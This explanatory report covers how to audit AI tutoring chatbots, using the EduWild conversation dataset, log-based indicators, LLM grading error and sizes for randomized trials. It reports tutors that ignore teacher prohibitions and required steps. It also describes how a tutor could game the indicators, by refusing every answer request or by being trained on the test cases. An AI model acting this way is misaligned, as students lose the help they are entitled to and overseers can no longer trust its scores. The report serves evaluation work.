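Logs of real conversations avoid the problem of unrealistic students. The EduWild dataset, which Liu and colleagues described in October 2026, comes from an online course in which college teachers built chatbots on Playlab, a nonprofit platform. It has 1,726 conversations with 217 chatbots. The researchers analysed the 900 in which the intended users, mostly students, used one of 35 published chatbots. They also had each teacher's instructions, so they could compare what a chatbot did with what the teacher wanted.

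They defined 29 kinds of failure in four groups. The table shows the most common failure in each group, as a share of the 900 conversations.

| Group | Kinds of failure | An example | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 7 | Contradicts what it said earlier | Does something the teacher prohibited (16.6%) |
| Workflow | 9 | Ignores a question about a due date | Skips a step the teacher required (53.8%) |
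| Diagnostic | 6 | Calls a valid proof wrong because it isn't the model answer | None above 10% |
| Pedagogical | 7 | Gives five hints about a definition the student could look up | Gives too much information at once (27.1%) |

Many chatbots were hard to use for reasons unrelated to the subject, and this kind of difficulty doesn't help anyone learn. In 37.1% of conversations, they gave too much information at once or asked several questions in one message and the student answered at most one. In 57.1% of the cases where chatbots gave answers too early, they had also failed to find out what the student knew or had tried.

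Two researchers labelled 45 conversations separately, reaching a kappa of 0.71, and then settled their disagreements. An LLM labelled the rest. On the same 45 conversations, its kappa with the agreed labels was a high 0.85, but this figure combines all 29 failures. Only 8.6% of conversations contained an early answer, so a sample of 45 would have about four, too few to show how reliably the LLM detects early answers.

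The five busiest chatbots accounted for 56.4% of the conversations, so the overall rates mainly describe those five. The typical conversation lasted 3.2 minutes. Students used the chatbots without accounts, which protected their privacy but made it impossible to find out what any of them could do a week later.

### Five figures to take from a log

An auditor can use the five indicators below, rather than 29 categories, to check whether a tutor gives too much or too little help. The indicators are the author's synthesis and draw on the definitions in EduWild and the chemistry study by Ahtisham and colleagues.

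| Indicator | Formula | How a bad tutor could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Early answers | Problems where the tutor gave the answer before any attempt ÷ problems that called for an attempt | Never give answers |
| Impasse length | Stuck messages ÷ impasses | Give the answer straight away |
| Errors left at exit | Sessions that ended before the student corrected an error ÷ sessions with an error | Let students copy the correction |
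| Right answers rejected | Right answers the tutor called wrong ÷ all right answers | Accept everything |
| Help requests ignored | Requests the next reply didn't address ÷ all requests for help | Send everyone the same explanation |

As in the chemistry study, a stuck message contains an error, doubt or a request for help, and an unbroken run of them counts as one impasse. The chemistry logs contain 6,630 stuck messages in 4,170 impasses, so the average length is

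6,630 ÷ 4,170 ≈ 1.6 messages.

Even with an average this low, a few students may have been stuck for ten turns, so the auditor should also report how many impasses lasted longer than three messages.

The last column shows why no company should publish just one of these figures. A tutor that refuses every request for an answer gets a perfect score on early answers, but its students may have long impasses and leave with errors uncorrected.

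Rare faults are difficult to count with an LLM. Suppose a tutor wrongly rejects 20 of 1,000 correct answers. An LLM grader catches 18 of these but also wrongly flags 3% of the other 980, or about 29. The measured rate would be 4.7% instead of 2%, and most of the flags would be false. People should therefore check the flagged cases and a random sample of the rest. In maths, ordinary software can often check whether an answer was correct.

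Even accurate figures describe only what happened during the session. A student who leaves with a mistake may correct it in class the next morning, and one who types the right equation may have forgotten by then why it is right.

### Testing students later, without the tutor

To find out whether a tutor's challenge helps, someone has to assign students at random to different versions and test all of them later without it. Such a trial needs many students because the effects are usually small. With two equal groups, the usual approximation is

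students per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect size)².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real and as large as expected. For an effect of 0.1 SD, about the median in education trials, this comes to

2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 1,570 students per group.

The fencing experiment had about 100 people in each group. By the same formula, that is enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or more, so the 0.24 SD result needs repeating with more people.

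A trial needs even more students if it assigns whole classes. Students in the same class share a teacher and tend to have similar scores, so 25 classmates provide less information than 25 unrelated students. If the correlation within classes is 0.1, the multiplier is

1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4,

which raises the requirement to about 5,300 students per group, or some 214 classes. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be about 9,100. It is therefore better for the software to assign students individually, as NUMI's did, unless teachers have to change their lessons to suit the tutor.

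Testing students before the trial can reduce the number of students needed. If scores on that test have a correlation of 0.7 with final scores, adjusting for them roughly halves the 1,570 per group, to about 800. The trial also has to allow for students who miss the final test. If a fifth of them will, getting 1,570 results per group requires starting with about 1,960 students in each.

Teachers should choose the test questions, or at least check them. Worden and colleagues asked four LLMs which of two maths questions better separated strong students from weak ones, and all four did worse than guessing.

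### A plan for an audit

This plan is also the author's synthesis. It compares versions of a tutor that differ only in when help arrives. Each version shows the next step and explains it, one after the first wrong answer, another after three stuck replies, and a third after six. Every student gets the same model, problems, explanations and total practice time. Ordinary software counts the stuck replies, so that the versions don't become alike when the model ignores an instruction. Students take a test without the tutor a week later and, if possible, another after a month. Some of the questions should be unlike those they practised.

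Before the trial starts, the auditor should publish the main measure and how they will analyse it. Otherwise a company could try several measures and report the one that makes its tutor look best.

The auditor should also report results by prior knowledge, as measured by the test given before the trial. If waiting for help raises the stronger half's scores by 0.1 SD and lowers the weaker half's by 0.1 SD, the average effect is zero and the tutor looks harmless. Small trials aren't enough to check for this, because detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the effects on the two halves takes roughly 6,300 students per group, about four times as many as detecting an average effect of that size.

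The results must include students who stop using the tutor. In a school, they can take the final test with the rest of the class. Many people learning at home won't come back for a test, so the auditor should report how many are missing from each group. If the version that waits longest to help also loses the most students, the ones who remain may just be the most determined.

The results apply only to the version tested, and a company can replace the model behind a tutor overnight. Google replaced its model between Jacobs and colleagues' trial run and their Scratch lessons, and its platform offered only the latest version.

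Nobody can run a large trial after every update, but replaying saved impasses is quick, as Ahtisham and colleagues showed with their 150 examples. With 150 replies, a rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so a replay would catch only large changes. The auditor should then calculate the five indicators from the first weeks of real use, and repeat the trial if they have changed much. Some of the saved impasses should stay secret, because a tutor trained on the test cases can score higher without students learning any more.

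To check any of this, an independent auditor needs access to the logs and has to choose the sample themselves. Liu and colleagues replaced personal details with placeholders, and plan to share the conversations only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone or use the data commercially. They warn that a conversation can still reveal who someone is. An audit also has to connect conversations with test scores. To allow this, the school could give each student a random code and keep the list of names, while the auditor works on a secure system that prevents copying messages. Students and parents should know about this before the tutor is switched on.

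### Who could run an audit, and what companies disclose

A teacher could replay a few moments when students got stuck and read fifty conversations. A trial comparing three versions needs about 4,700 students, so a large school district, a group of universities or an education ministry would probably have to run it. The buyer should choose the auditor, as the University of Maryland did for its assistant. Nonprofits such as Accelerate can also commission trials. Schools have the most influence before they sign a contract, when they can make access to logs a condition of buying.

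Companies already have much of what they need to learn whether a harder version of a tutor teaches more. Duolingo, for example, plans thousands of A/B tests a year, so it can assign users to different versions at random. A company like this would mainly have to add a later test, taken without the app, and let someone outside the company analyse the results.

Companies now differ in what they disclose. Google and Eedi reported how often LearnLM's drafts contained errors in their trial and how often human tutors changed them. Eedi has also released the chats with human tutors that Scarlatos and colleagues used, and ASSISTments has released 1.7 million pupils' answers. Duolingo tells shareholders how many people use its app each day, while OpenAI and Anthropic publish guidelines for how their models should behave. A school can't learn from user numbers or guidelines how often a tutor rejects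 right answers, how long it leaves students stuck, or what they can do without it a month later.
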